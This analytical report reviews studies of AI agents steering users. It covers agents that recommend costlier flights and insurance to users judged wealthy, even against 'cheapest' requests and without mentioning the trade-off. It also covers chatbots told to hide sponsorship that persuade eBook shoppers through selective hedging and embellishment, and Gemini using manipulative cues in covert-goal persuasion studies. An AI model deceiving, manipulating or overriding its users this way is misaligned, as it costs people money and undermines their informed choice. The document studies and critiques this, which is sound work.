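Users can leave their income out of a profile, but it is harder to remove signs of it from their email. In part of the experiment, the agent had no profile and could open only the user's emails. Each inbox held ten, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users, so the agent could learn about a user's wealth only by opening the emails. The table shows the gap between rich and poor users on flights for three models.

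| What the agent could see | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject lines only | −$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Any two emails | $248 | $175 | $149 |
| All ten emails | $59 | $91 | $41 |
| The whole profile | $198 | $177 | $92 |
| The profile without finances | $4 | $17 | −$1 |
| The profile without the job | $224 | $197 | $123 |

Across the models, access to the full inbox alone produced a gap on flights about a third as large as access to the profile did. But the inference was easy, because one of the two emails about finances concerned the user's tax return and stated their income or capital gains. The result shows that agents use financial facts from the mailbox in an unrelated task, which is worrying, but it isn't evidence that they can deduce wealth from faint clues.

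The gap was often larger when the agent could open only two emails than when it could open all ten. With a limit of two, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two emails about money in 97% of trials, although booking a flight requires neither. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the other emails weaken the impression of wealth when the agent reads more. There were exceptions (for insurance, Opus's gap was largest at four emails), but the pattern suggests that limiting how much an agent reads is a poor safeguard if the agent chooses what to read.

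The researchers then simulated a privacy setting by blocking the agent's access to one part of the user's profile at a time. Blocking financial information nearly eliminated the gap on flights for every model. Blocking any other part usually left most of the gap, and sometimes widened it. The largest increase they highlight was for GPT-5.5 on insurance, where hiding the user's job raised the gap from $122 to $171 a month, or 40%. Hiding the job also raised Opus's gap by 12%, but reduced GPT-5-mini's.

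The researchers think the models put more weight on the remaining financial information when the user's job is hidden. This is plausible because half of the wealthy users in the experiment had low-paid jobs, so the job often contradicted the bank balance, and hiding it removed the contradiction.

The same design makes hiding users' finances look more effective than it would probably be in real life. Every combination of attributes appeared equally often, so an Alex with an executive's job was no more likely to be wealthy than one who worked by the hour. Once the finances were hidden, the agent had no other way to tell rich users from poorer ones, so the gap had to shrink to almost nothing. Real executives usually have more money than hourly workers, so an agent that sees a job title and an address could probably still guess which users are rich.

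Priyanshu and colleagues warn of this, and conclude that limiting an agent's data is not enough without also limiting what it infers. The conclusion seems right, but this part of their experiment can't test it. A better test would use invented people whose jobs, homes and savings are correlated as they are in a real population, and hide the savings from the agent.

### When the user asks for the cheapest option

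Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users than to poor users even when both asked for the cheapest, a request that leaves an agent very little room for judgment compared with an open one. The recommended options averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor users.

The paper's discussion section mistakenly describes the $208 as the amount users overpaid relative to the cheapest option. It is actually the difference between the two groups' averages. Subtracting the $91 fare from $336 doesn't give the overpayment either, because the agent had to recommend five flights, and the five cheapest average more than $91. Still, the poor users' average was $128, so the same model could find a much cheaper set of flights.

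GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did far better, with gaps of only $21 and $20 when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Opus had the largest gap overall, so most of it probably came from requests that left the price open or asked for comfort. A plain instruction removed most of the problem for these two models, so the paper's conclusion that agents override their users' preferences "in most cases" goes further than these results support. Its abstract is more careful and attributes this to "some agents".

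When a model recommended a more expensive flight to a wealthy user who had asked for the cheapest, it rarely mentioned that it had weighed price against other factors. A traveller who remembers paying $400 last time might be pleased with a $336 fare and not realise that a cheaper one was available.

A numerical limit worked better than the word "cheapest". With a limit of $200 on flights, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model that has inferred what its user is like interprets "cheapest" as "cheapest for someone like you". A number is less open to interpretation. It also restricts the gap directly, because an agent that obeys the limit can only recommend flights between $91 and $200.

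Setting a price limit is therefore sensible, but the user needs some idea of market prices first. Someone who sets a limit of $200 may still pay $109 more than necessary. The provider could protect users better with ordinary software that sorts the options by price and always shows the cheapest when a user asks for it. This would work whatever the model had inferred about the user.

### Whether richer users want better options

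The agents may just have been suggesting what each user was likely to want. Wealthy people do buy more comfortable seats, and a good human assistant wouldn't show an executive and a student the same list of flights. If most rich users would choose the more expensive flight anyway, the agent has saved them some searching.

Priyanshu and colleagues largely accept this for open requests. They say that the gap has no clear implication for users' welfare and that wealthier people might prefer what they got. But they argue that the objection fails when the user has asked for the cheapest option, because the agent has then replaced the user's goal with another. They also argue that using an email about a retirement account to choose a flight breaches contextual integrity even if the traveller likes the flight, since the email had nothing to do with travel.

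The reply about the cheapest option is convincing, but of the three models whose prices the paper breaks down by request, it applies mainly to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The privacy argument covers more cases but is easier to dispute. Some people connect a mailbox so that the agent will learn their tastes, and they may not mind if it also learns their budget. The experiment had no real users, so it doesn't show what they would be willing to let the agent learn.

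The objection is weaker than it seems for insurance. A person with large savings can pay a $5,000 hospital bill without much trouble, so they often need a low deductible less than someone who lives from one pay cheque to the next. Yet the models recommended the more comprehensive plans to the rich. This looks more like associating wealth with expensive things than judging what each person needs.

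Poor users can also lose out in ways that the gap doesn't measure. A cheap health plan with a high deductible may be a bad choice for someone with a chronic illness. When suggesting PhD programmes, the agents tended to show poorer applicants fully funded places and richer ones higher-ranked universities. Applicants without money do need funding, but some may never have seen a more prestigious programme that would also have funded them.

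Priyanshu and colleagues call the whole pattern "adversarial delegation", meaning that the access that makes a personal agent useful also lets it act against its user. They don't assume that the agent has intentions. Their formal definition requires only that recommendations cost more on average for wealthy users who didn't ask for this. That includes upgrades users would welcome, so "adversarial" is too strong for some of what they measured, while "steering" fits all of it. In the terms used earlier, this is a tendency that nobody asked for, unlike steering that a seller orders and pays for.

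### How far the result carries

Real users may fare better or worse than the 32 invented ones. They could reply that the flights are too expensive, whereas the invented users sent only one message. But an agent that remembers its user for months may form a much stronger impression of their wealth than one that has read ten emails. When the researchers put the whole profile in the agent's instructions, roughly as a product with a memory might, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap on flights rose from $177 to $249, while Opus's fell from $198 to $136.

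The users were also either rich or poor, which probably made the signal clearer than it usually is. The agents' general instructions were neutral, and Priyanshu and colleagues did not test an instruction to ignore the user's wealth, although it would be the easiest remedy to try and a provider could add it in a day. They have released their software, so others can test that instruction and newer models.

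Users can run a rough version of the experiment themselves by making the same request to their own agent and to a chatbot that knows nothing about them, then comparing the prices of the options each suggests. One comparison proves little because a model's answers vary, but a difference that recurs over several purchases would be a reason to look more closely.

### Agents with access to real accounts

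In the experiment, the agents had to look for signs of wealth, but AI companies now invite users to connect their bank accounts. Quartz (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a service that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't move money.

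Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) announced a similar feature in November. Claude sees balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions for the accounts a user connects. In one example, it adds up a month's spending, notes four payments due, and calculates that the user will have $1,393.22 left before payday. The answer is useful, and it is also quite a precise estimate of what the user can afford to spend.

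Anthropic promises that the feature has no advertising or sponsored recommendations, and says it isn't designed to give investment advice. The promise removes one reason to steer users, but the models in the experiment had no sponsors either, and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. Read-only access stops an agent from spending the user's money, but the agent can still use the balance to decide what to recommend.

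Banks are more cautious about these connections. Bank of America recently warned its customers not to give their passwords to AI assistants, according to *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026). Plaid avoids this risk because users sign in to the bank themselves and Claude never sees the password.

Businesses also want their own agents to see customers' accounts. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes software that lets a company's agent ask to connect a customer's bank account during a conversation, for example about refinancing a loan. The customer may get a faster answer, but the agent works for the company, and a lender who can see how badly someone needs the money has a stronger negotiating position.

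Dots make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the agent never receives the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the check can be a fingerprint or face scan, and that OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time. The check doesn't protect a user who approves a $601 ticket because the agent never mentioned the one for $91.

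Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in September that Robinhood, an American brokerage, would give all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that buy and sell investments. Customers give instructions in plain English, from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a strategy that runs overnight. More than 150,000 had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

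Each Robinhood agent trades from a separate account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time. This protects the rest of the customer's savings if the agent makes a mistake. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers approve each order by default but can let the agent trade alone. Roberts instead describes approval as something customers opt into, so the default is unclear.

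Robinhood's agents are platform agents, since the company earns money when its customers trade. An agent that suggested a few more trades each month would benefit Robinhood but hurt many small investors. There is no evidence that its agents do this. Roberts describes the company's position as being that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that following the agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. But Robinhood, unlike most friends, runs the brokerage and earns money from the trades. A human investment adviser would owe the customer a legal duty of loyalty. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), American lawmakers had already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, about investor protection in this kind of trading.

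One of the models in Robinhood's demonstration was Opus 4.8. A model that steers rich users towards more expensive flights won't necessarily steer them towards riskier investments too, but researchers could easily check by giving the same trading instructions to agents whose invented customers differ only in wealth.

### The quality of the financial advice

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI worked with more than 50 financial professionals to build its own test of how well ChatGPT answers personal finance questions. Their involvement makes the test more credible, but an average score wouldn't show how much the worst answers would cost users. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the model behind the finance features when they launched, scored 60% on FinanceAgent, a benchmark of tasks such as analysing companies' earnings reports. Professional analysts do that kind of work, and it has little to do with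 personal decisions such as whether to pay off a credit card before saving for a car.

A test that scores one answer at a time can also miss the kind of steering that Priyanshu and colleagues found. A $400 flight can look like a reasonable suggestion for a wealthy traveller, and a grader who sees only that conversation may give it full marks. The grader can detect the steering by comparing that suggestion with what the agent offered a poorer person who asked for the same thing.

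## Sponsored recommendations, an experiment with 2,012 shoppers

No sponsor was influencing the models that recommended more expensive flights to richer users. But a company that sells advertising has a reason to steer users on purpose, and OpenAI has sold advertising since February 2026.

OpenAI first showed ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, to American adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Less than 200 days later, the ads were earning $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

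### Ads beside the answer

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), each ad is labeled "sponsored" and appears apart from the answer. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI keeps ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics" and gives health, mental health and politics as examples, so it is unclear whether loans and insurance count.

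Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads under these rules. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, require one of those plans, so they have no ads for now.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. This is compatible with OpenAI's promise as long as the auction result doesn't affect the model that writes the answer.

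The promise may not last. When OpenAI announced its plans, the blogger Reece (2026) argued that a company earning money from ads will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. OpenAI is already under some pressure. A few days before it announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). In October OpenAI added a more visual ad format and better tools for measuring an ad's effect (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Neither change affects the answers, but a chatbot that recommended the advertiser's product in its answers would probably sell more of it.

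Meta has promised to keep Muse's conversations away from its advertising business, but Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Some of that money could come from subscriptions. Meta could also take a commission on what Muse buys without breaking its promise. A commission would give Meta much the same reason to favour certain sellers as advertising would.

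### Five ways to promote a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much a company could gain by letting sponsors influence an AI's answers. They ran the experiment in January and February with 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real, well-rated Kindle books costing between $2.99 and $10, and chose one to receive after the study.

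The researchers' software randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that showed ten books at a time, two of them sponsored. The others talked to a chatbot that suggested five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

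| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of each page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Put them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Put them first and argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
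| Concealed persuasion | Put them first and argued for them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A fifth of the books were chosen at random to be sponsored, so on average they were as good and as relevant as the others. Shoppers who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so a rate well above that is the effect of the promotion.

Search placement had no clear effect, since 22.4% could easily be chance. Moving from search to chat added 4.4 percentage points, which could also be chance. The instruction to persuade added another 34.4 percentage points. So people followed the chatbot when the company behind it had told it to sell, not merely because it was a chatbot or because a book came first. The five models did not differ significantly, so a shopper could not have avoided the effect by choosing another company's model.

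The abstract's claim that persuasion "nearly triples" the rate compared with search is accurate, but it depends on search placement having had almost no effect in this experiment. Paid placement may well work better in a real shop, where people scroll past hundreds of similar phone chargers, and the chatbot's advantage would then be smaller.

The names of the last three versions can also mislead. Even in the plain persuasion version, Salvi and colleagues told the models never to reveal that a book was sponsored. For concealed persuasion, they also told the models to avoid suspicion and write descriptions of similar length for all five books. The 61.2% and 40.7% figures therefore compare a more obvious form of persuasion with a more discreet one, both with instructions to hide the sponsorship.

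Both sets of instructions also told the models that the participants had consented to being deceived. This was true, and it may have made the models more willing to cooperate. The experiment can't show whether they would have treated real customers the same way without that assurance. But a dishonest company could include the same claim in its instructions, and the model would have no good way to check it.

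### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues read samples of the conversations and listed eleven strategies, six that make a book more attractive and five that make its rivals less attractive. They then used three newer language models to check every description in the 1,207 persuasion conversations for each strategy, and counted a strategy as present only if all three detected it.

The table covers the seven strategies for which the paper discusses the size of the difference in the plain persuasion version. For example, the difference would be 65 points if the chatbot used a strategy in 80% of its descriptions of sponsored books and 15% of its descriptions of other books.

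| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Difference in use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Praised the book more than the catalogue description justified | 96 points more for sponsored books |
| Personalization | Connected the book to the shopper's stated tastes | 65 points more for sponsored books |
| Embellishment | Made plausible claims about its reception that the catalogue couldn't confirm | 43 points more for sponsored books |
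| Social proof | Used its popularity as a reason to read it | 33 points more for sponsored books |
| Hard fabrication | Made a false claim, such as an invented award | 3 points more for sponsored books |
| Active hedging | Added caveats and warnings | 55 points more for other books |
| Understated description | Described the book so flatly that there was no reason to want it | 42 points more for other books |

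The remaining strategies were presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality, comparing a book unfavourably with another, and making unverifiable or false negative claims.

Suppose a shopper asks for novels about the Second World War and mentions liking family sagas. The chatbot might describe the sponsored novel in a long paragraph about three generations of one family, warn that the next book "takes a while to get going", and call a third "a war novel set in France". Even if all of this were true, the shopper would have a distorted picture, because the third book might be a family saga too.

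Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the rest and sounded more confident. They also scored slightly lower for analytical language in a standard text-analysis program, which doesn't suggest that careful argument persuaded people.

The strategies most closely associated with a sale made the alternatives look worse. Shoppers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every other book and never about the sponsored one than when it treated them equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalization. Praise showed no clear association with sales, perhaps because the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation to measure.

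These are correlations, because the chatbot chose its strategies during the conversation. It may have been more enthusiastic with shoppers who were already interested in the sponsored book. A better experiment would assign the strategies at random, for example by instructing half of the chatbots not to add caveats.

If the pattern is real, a ban on false claims would do little, because outright fabrication was rare and most of the selling relied on emphasis and omission. Some of it, such as pointing out that a book suits the reader, would be rational persuasion if the chatbot did the same for every book. It becomes steering when the chatbot does it mainly for sponsored books, and a shopper who reads one description at a time can't see that those books get different treatment.

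The discreet chatbots used these tactics less. The difference in personalization fell from 65 points to 33, in hedging from 55 to 38, and in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. They also sold less, and the measured changes in strategy and style statistically account for more than 90% of the drop in sales. A company that wanted to hide its steering would lose some sales, but it would still sell far more than with placement alone.

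### Whether shoppers noticed

After choosing, each shopper said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the share of these books that were in fact sponsored. The 17.9% average includes everyone, with shoppers who noticed no bias counted as zero.

In the persuasion version, only 22.3% of shoppers reported any bias. With concealment, 14.6% did, which isn't reliably higher than the 11.7% among people who used the search page. Some people will always say they noticed something, and those in the search group who did were barely better than chance at naming the sponsored books.

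Shoppers who noticed persuasion, however, were usually right about it. On average, 80% of the books they named were sponsored, and the figure was 68% even when the chatbot was discreet. Shoppers missed persuasion mostly because they never became suspicious. A general warning to be careful might therefore help more than teaching people to recognise particular tricks, although nobody in this experiment received only such a warning.

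The 35.1% accuracy in the labelled version may understate how many people noticed the labels. Salvi and colleagues write that nearly two in three of these participants failed to identify the promoted products despite the labels. But the survey asked people which books the chatbot had favoured only if they had first reported "bias". Someone could see the label, understand it and still answer no, because they didn't think a labelled advertisement was a bias. The researchers suggest something similar, that people may have registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. It would have been better to ask which of the books were sponsored.

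Shoppers' satisfaction also didn't indicate whether they had been steered. On a five-point scale, they rated their experience 4.16 both with a chatbot that tried to persuade them and with one that only put sponsored books first, compared with 3.85 for the search page. OpenAI reported in March that its ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Harmless ads would produce that result, but so would ads that steer people without their noticing.

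### Whether persuasion harmed the shoppers

Steering people to a book they enjoy doesn't seem very wrong. Salvi and colleagues tested how much shoppers valued their choices by offering each of them $1 instead of the book. They then told the shoppers the study's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again.

| Version | Kept the book | Change after learning of the sponsorship |
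|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Before they learned the truth, shoppers whom the chatbots had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as other shoppers did. They were also about as confident that the book suited them and about as likely to say they would read it within a month. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created "genuine conviction".

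That may be so, but a good salesman convinces people whether or not the product is any good. The shoppers made this decision minutes after the sales pitch and before reading a page of the book. The test is also rather crude. More than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them didn't value their choice much. And given the margin of error, persuasion could have lowered the keep rate by almost 5 points compared with search, or raised it by almost 14.

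The fall after the reveal is easier to interpret. In the persuasion version, the number of people keeping the book fell by about one-seventh, though most still kept it. They had learned nothing new about the plot or the writing, only how they had come to choose the book. Some who changed their minds probably concluded that the praise was unreliable, while others may just have been annoyed at being deceived.

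Manipulation can also harm the decision itself. In El-Sayed and colleagues' account, weakening someone's reasoning is wrong even if the outcome is fine. A chatbot that played down four books for reasons unrelated to the reader seems a fairly clear case of this harm, although a mild one when the reader gets a decent free novel.

The experiment didn't include a chatbot that gave its honest opinion of all five books, which would have helped measure the harm of sponsorship. In the placement version, the chatbot showed only the catalogue's descriptions. An honest adviser might have found people books they valued much more. If so, the harm would include the good advice that shoppers missed, which a comparison with a search page can't measure.

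### From novels to loans

Choosing a book is a matter of taste, and every title in this catalogue came from a list of readers' favourites, so replacing one with another does the reader little harm. But one loan can be plainly worse than another. Someone who borrows $10,000 over five years at 12% instead of 9% pays about $890 more in interest.

People would probably resist more when so much is at stake. They might compare offers elsewhere or ask a friend, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online. A borrower can also ask the chatbot to sort the loans by total cost, and there is no equivalent measure for choosing between novels.

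But steering could also work better. Most people know what kind of novel they like, but far fewer can judge an insurance policy's exclusions, so they have to rely more on the adviser when buying insurance. Hedging is also easier to justify, because every policy has drawbacks that a chatbot can mention selectively without lying. And real sponsorship isn't random. The lender with the most expensive loans may be able to pay the most for each customer, in which case the sponsored option would tend to be worse than the rest.

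The experiment therefore can't provide an estimate of the effect for loans or insurance. It shows that current models can steer the choice of an unsuspecting person who has no strong preference and no way to check. These conditions hold for many of the small decisions people leave to a personal agent, such as which plumber to call or which hotel to book.

The chatbot in the experiment had only what a shopper typed in a session of a few minutes, and no advertiser was trying to match books to readers. A personal agent with access to months of a user's email could personalise its advice much more convincingly. Repeated use might lead people to trust the agent, or to become sceptical after enough bad experiences. An agent that places orders itself wouldn't need to persuade the user to buy.

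### What a label can do

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is to make companies disclose it. With a warning and a label, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that labels don't work, because the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 15 points to a small increase. The two versions also ran about two weeks apart with separately recruited participants, which makes the comparison a little less reliable than one within a single experiment.

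Even a 15-point reduction would leave 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance. This isn't very surprising, because the label barely changed the recommendations themselves. The chatbot still praised the sponsored book and neglected the others, and it occasionally presented the sponsorship as a mark of quality. A shopper who distrusts the labelled book still has only the chatbot's dull descriptions of the other four.

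If OpenAI follows its rules, ChatGPT's ads appear beside the answer and don't change it, which makes them closer to the experiment's placement version than to persuasion. The experiment gives no reason to think that these ads steer many people. It suggests that keeping the sponsor out of the answer protects users much more than labeling the ad "sponsored" does.

A later study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked at ads of this kind, which leave the answer unchanged. The researchers inserted a short ad into 258 conversations before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a label. People compared the versions in pairs, making 18,576 judgments. When the ad was labelled, their preferences shifted towards having it at the end. They also tended to prefer positions where the ad was harder to notice.

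Ai and colleagues measured what people said they liked, not what they bought, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the eBook experiment. But it points to a problem with letting companies decide how to label their ads. A company that designs for what users find most pleasant will tend to make its ads less conspicuous. According to Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, Google's search ads once had a coloured background, which eventually faded to white. ChatGPT's ads currently have a grey background.

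Users seem to want disclosure. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% considered them acceptable. The most common concern was trust and objectivity. The survey was tiny and predates ChatGPT's ads, so it is weak evidence of how people feel now that they have seen them.

Salvi and colleagues think labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use, and having independent auditors inspect the instructions that companies give their models. Separation looks the most promising, because a model can't favour sponsors if it has no information about who is paying. Limits on technique would be hard to enforce, because a single caveat about a slow opening chapter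 may be fair.

Outsiders could also check OpenAI's promise without seeing its instructions to ChatGPT. Before ads arrive in a new country, they could ask ChatGPT several thousand questions about products there, then repeat the questions a few months later. If brands that had begun to advertise appeared more often in the second set of answers, but similar brands without ads did not, that would suggest OpenAI had broken its promise.

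## Manipulation over money, health and policy in nine Google DeepMind studies

A chatbot that can sell someone a novel may not be able to sell them an investment or a health supplement. Akbulut and colleagues tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro could persuade people about money, health and public policy. They ran one study on each topic in Britain, the United States and India, nine in all, with 10,101 participants. Google DeepMind published the studies in March 2026.

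### The tasks

Participants recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after receiving one-sided information. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of roughly equal size. One group turned over cards that argued for one side. The other two chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as moving them into the riskier of two funds. For one of these groups (the manipulation group), the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other (the covert-goal group), they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

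In the investment task, people believed they were testing a new platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a fund of large, established companies and a fund of young technology companies. The first might gain about $80 in a good year and lose $20 in a bad one, while the second might gain or lose $250. After the chat or the cards, they could change the split. Each person then received an extra $1, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. The researchers said they would run the strategy through past market data, and that the result could double the dollar or halve it.

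In the supplement task, people picked a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two invented products. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other took at least an hour and had few side effects. People could give up a fifth of their bonus for a three-day trial of a product, or all of it for seven days. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.

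No money was actually at risk. The researchers explained afterwards that nobody had run the market data, and the supplements and campaign groups didn't exist. But participants believed they could lose some of their pay, so their choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, though a dollar is much less to risk than a pension.

### How often people changed their minds

Akbulut and colleagues define "efficacy" as how often beliefs or actions changed, compared with the cards. They counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side Gemini or the cards had argued for. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward that side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. They also counted commitments of money and commitments that cost nothing, such as asking to speak to a financial adviser.

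The studies report their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the group that read the cards. Among investors who could have strengthened their belief, 316 people in the manipulation group did so and 328 didn't, odds of 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 didn't, odds of 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The shares who strengthened their belief were 49% and 17%, so people in the manipulation group were about three times as likely to do so, not 4.76 times.

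In each table cell, the first ratio is for the manipulation group and the second is for the covert-goal group. Bold marks a difference from the cards that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Investments | Supplements | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** | **1.46** / **1.39** |
| Belief flipped | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 | **2.10** / **1.83** |
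| Free commitment | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 | **1.34** / **1.25** |
| Money committed | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 | 1.25 / 1.25 |

Gemini was most effective with investments, where it changed what people did with their own dollar. The dollar was staked by 62% of the manipulation group, 60% of the covert-goal group and 52% of the card readers. People staked it on whichever strategy they had chosen, so the stake measures their confidence in that strategy, whether or not it was the one Gemini was promoting.

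Beliefs about supplements strengthened in 50% of the covert-goal group, compared with 58% of people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was least effective in health, but they acknowledge that the cards may explain part of this. The health cards were presented as reviews by other users and were very persuasive, while the investment cards were presented as analysts' opinions and strengthened beliefs in only 17% of readers. In the manipulation group alone, beliefs strengthened more often about supplements (59%) than about investments (49%), but flipped less often (55% compared with 65%).

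Gemini also seems to have argued less well about health. On a five-point scale, the covert-goal group rated its knowledge 2.78 for supplements and 4.06 for investments, and found it more repetitive about supplements. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety guardrails on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the guardrails protected people partly by weakening Gemini's arguments.

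Results from India differed from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed in only five of 12. Indian participants committed money more often in the health and policy tasks, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combine participants who chatted with an AI and those who read cards, so they show that Indians responded differently to the tasks as a whole, not necessarily to AI. The researchers also adapted the policies and funds to each country.

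### How often Gemini used manipulative tactics

The other main measure is propensity, the share of Gemini's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming an out-group, sowing doubt about other people or institutions, making someone doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. In the policy conversations, a separate AI model detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies to the manipulation group and 8.8% of replies to the covert-goal group.

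The second figure matters more for personal agents, because a provider is more likely to tell an agent what to promote than to frighten people. The researchers also simulated conversations with an AI playing the participant. Gemini used cues in 1.9% of replies when it only had to help the simulated person decide, and in 22.3%, more than ten times as often, when it had a side to argue for.

These counts are approximate. The model used to find cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human raters only 57% of the time on examples chosen to be difficult.

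More manipulative cues didn't reliably bring more success. In the policy studies, the manipulation group received more than three times as many replies with such cues as the covert-goal group, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In the investment studies, the instruction to manipulate made a clear difference only to strengthening beliefs, while in the supplement studies it made a difference to both belief measures.

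Results also varied by cue. Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those in which it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources tended to change more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Software that scanned an agent's messages for these cues would have flagged fewer than one in ten covert-goal replies in the policy studies, although these conversations worked about as well as the manipulative ones. People couldn't easily tell the difference either. In the investment task, the two groups agreed about equally (3.82 and 3.80 out of 5) that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

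It is also hard to tell from the results how much of Gemini's influence was manipulation. The efficacy measure does not distinguish people persuaded by a sound argument from people who gave in to pressure. The researchers counted manipulative cues in real conversations only for policy, so it is unclear how much manipulation contributed to the largest effects, which were on investments. No group discussed the funds with a chatbot that had no goal, and some people may have become more decisive simply because they could ask questions.

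### Why AI persuades so well

Other experiments suggest that much of AI's influence comes from how much information it provides. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more persuasive when they packed more information into their messages. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part, reports that the study covered 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues cite a similar explanation from Lin and colleagues, who had AI talk to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects there were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026).

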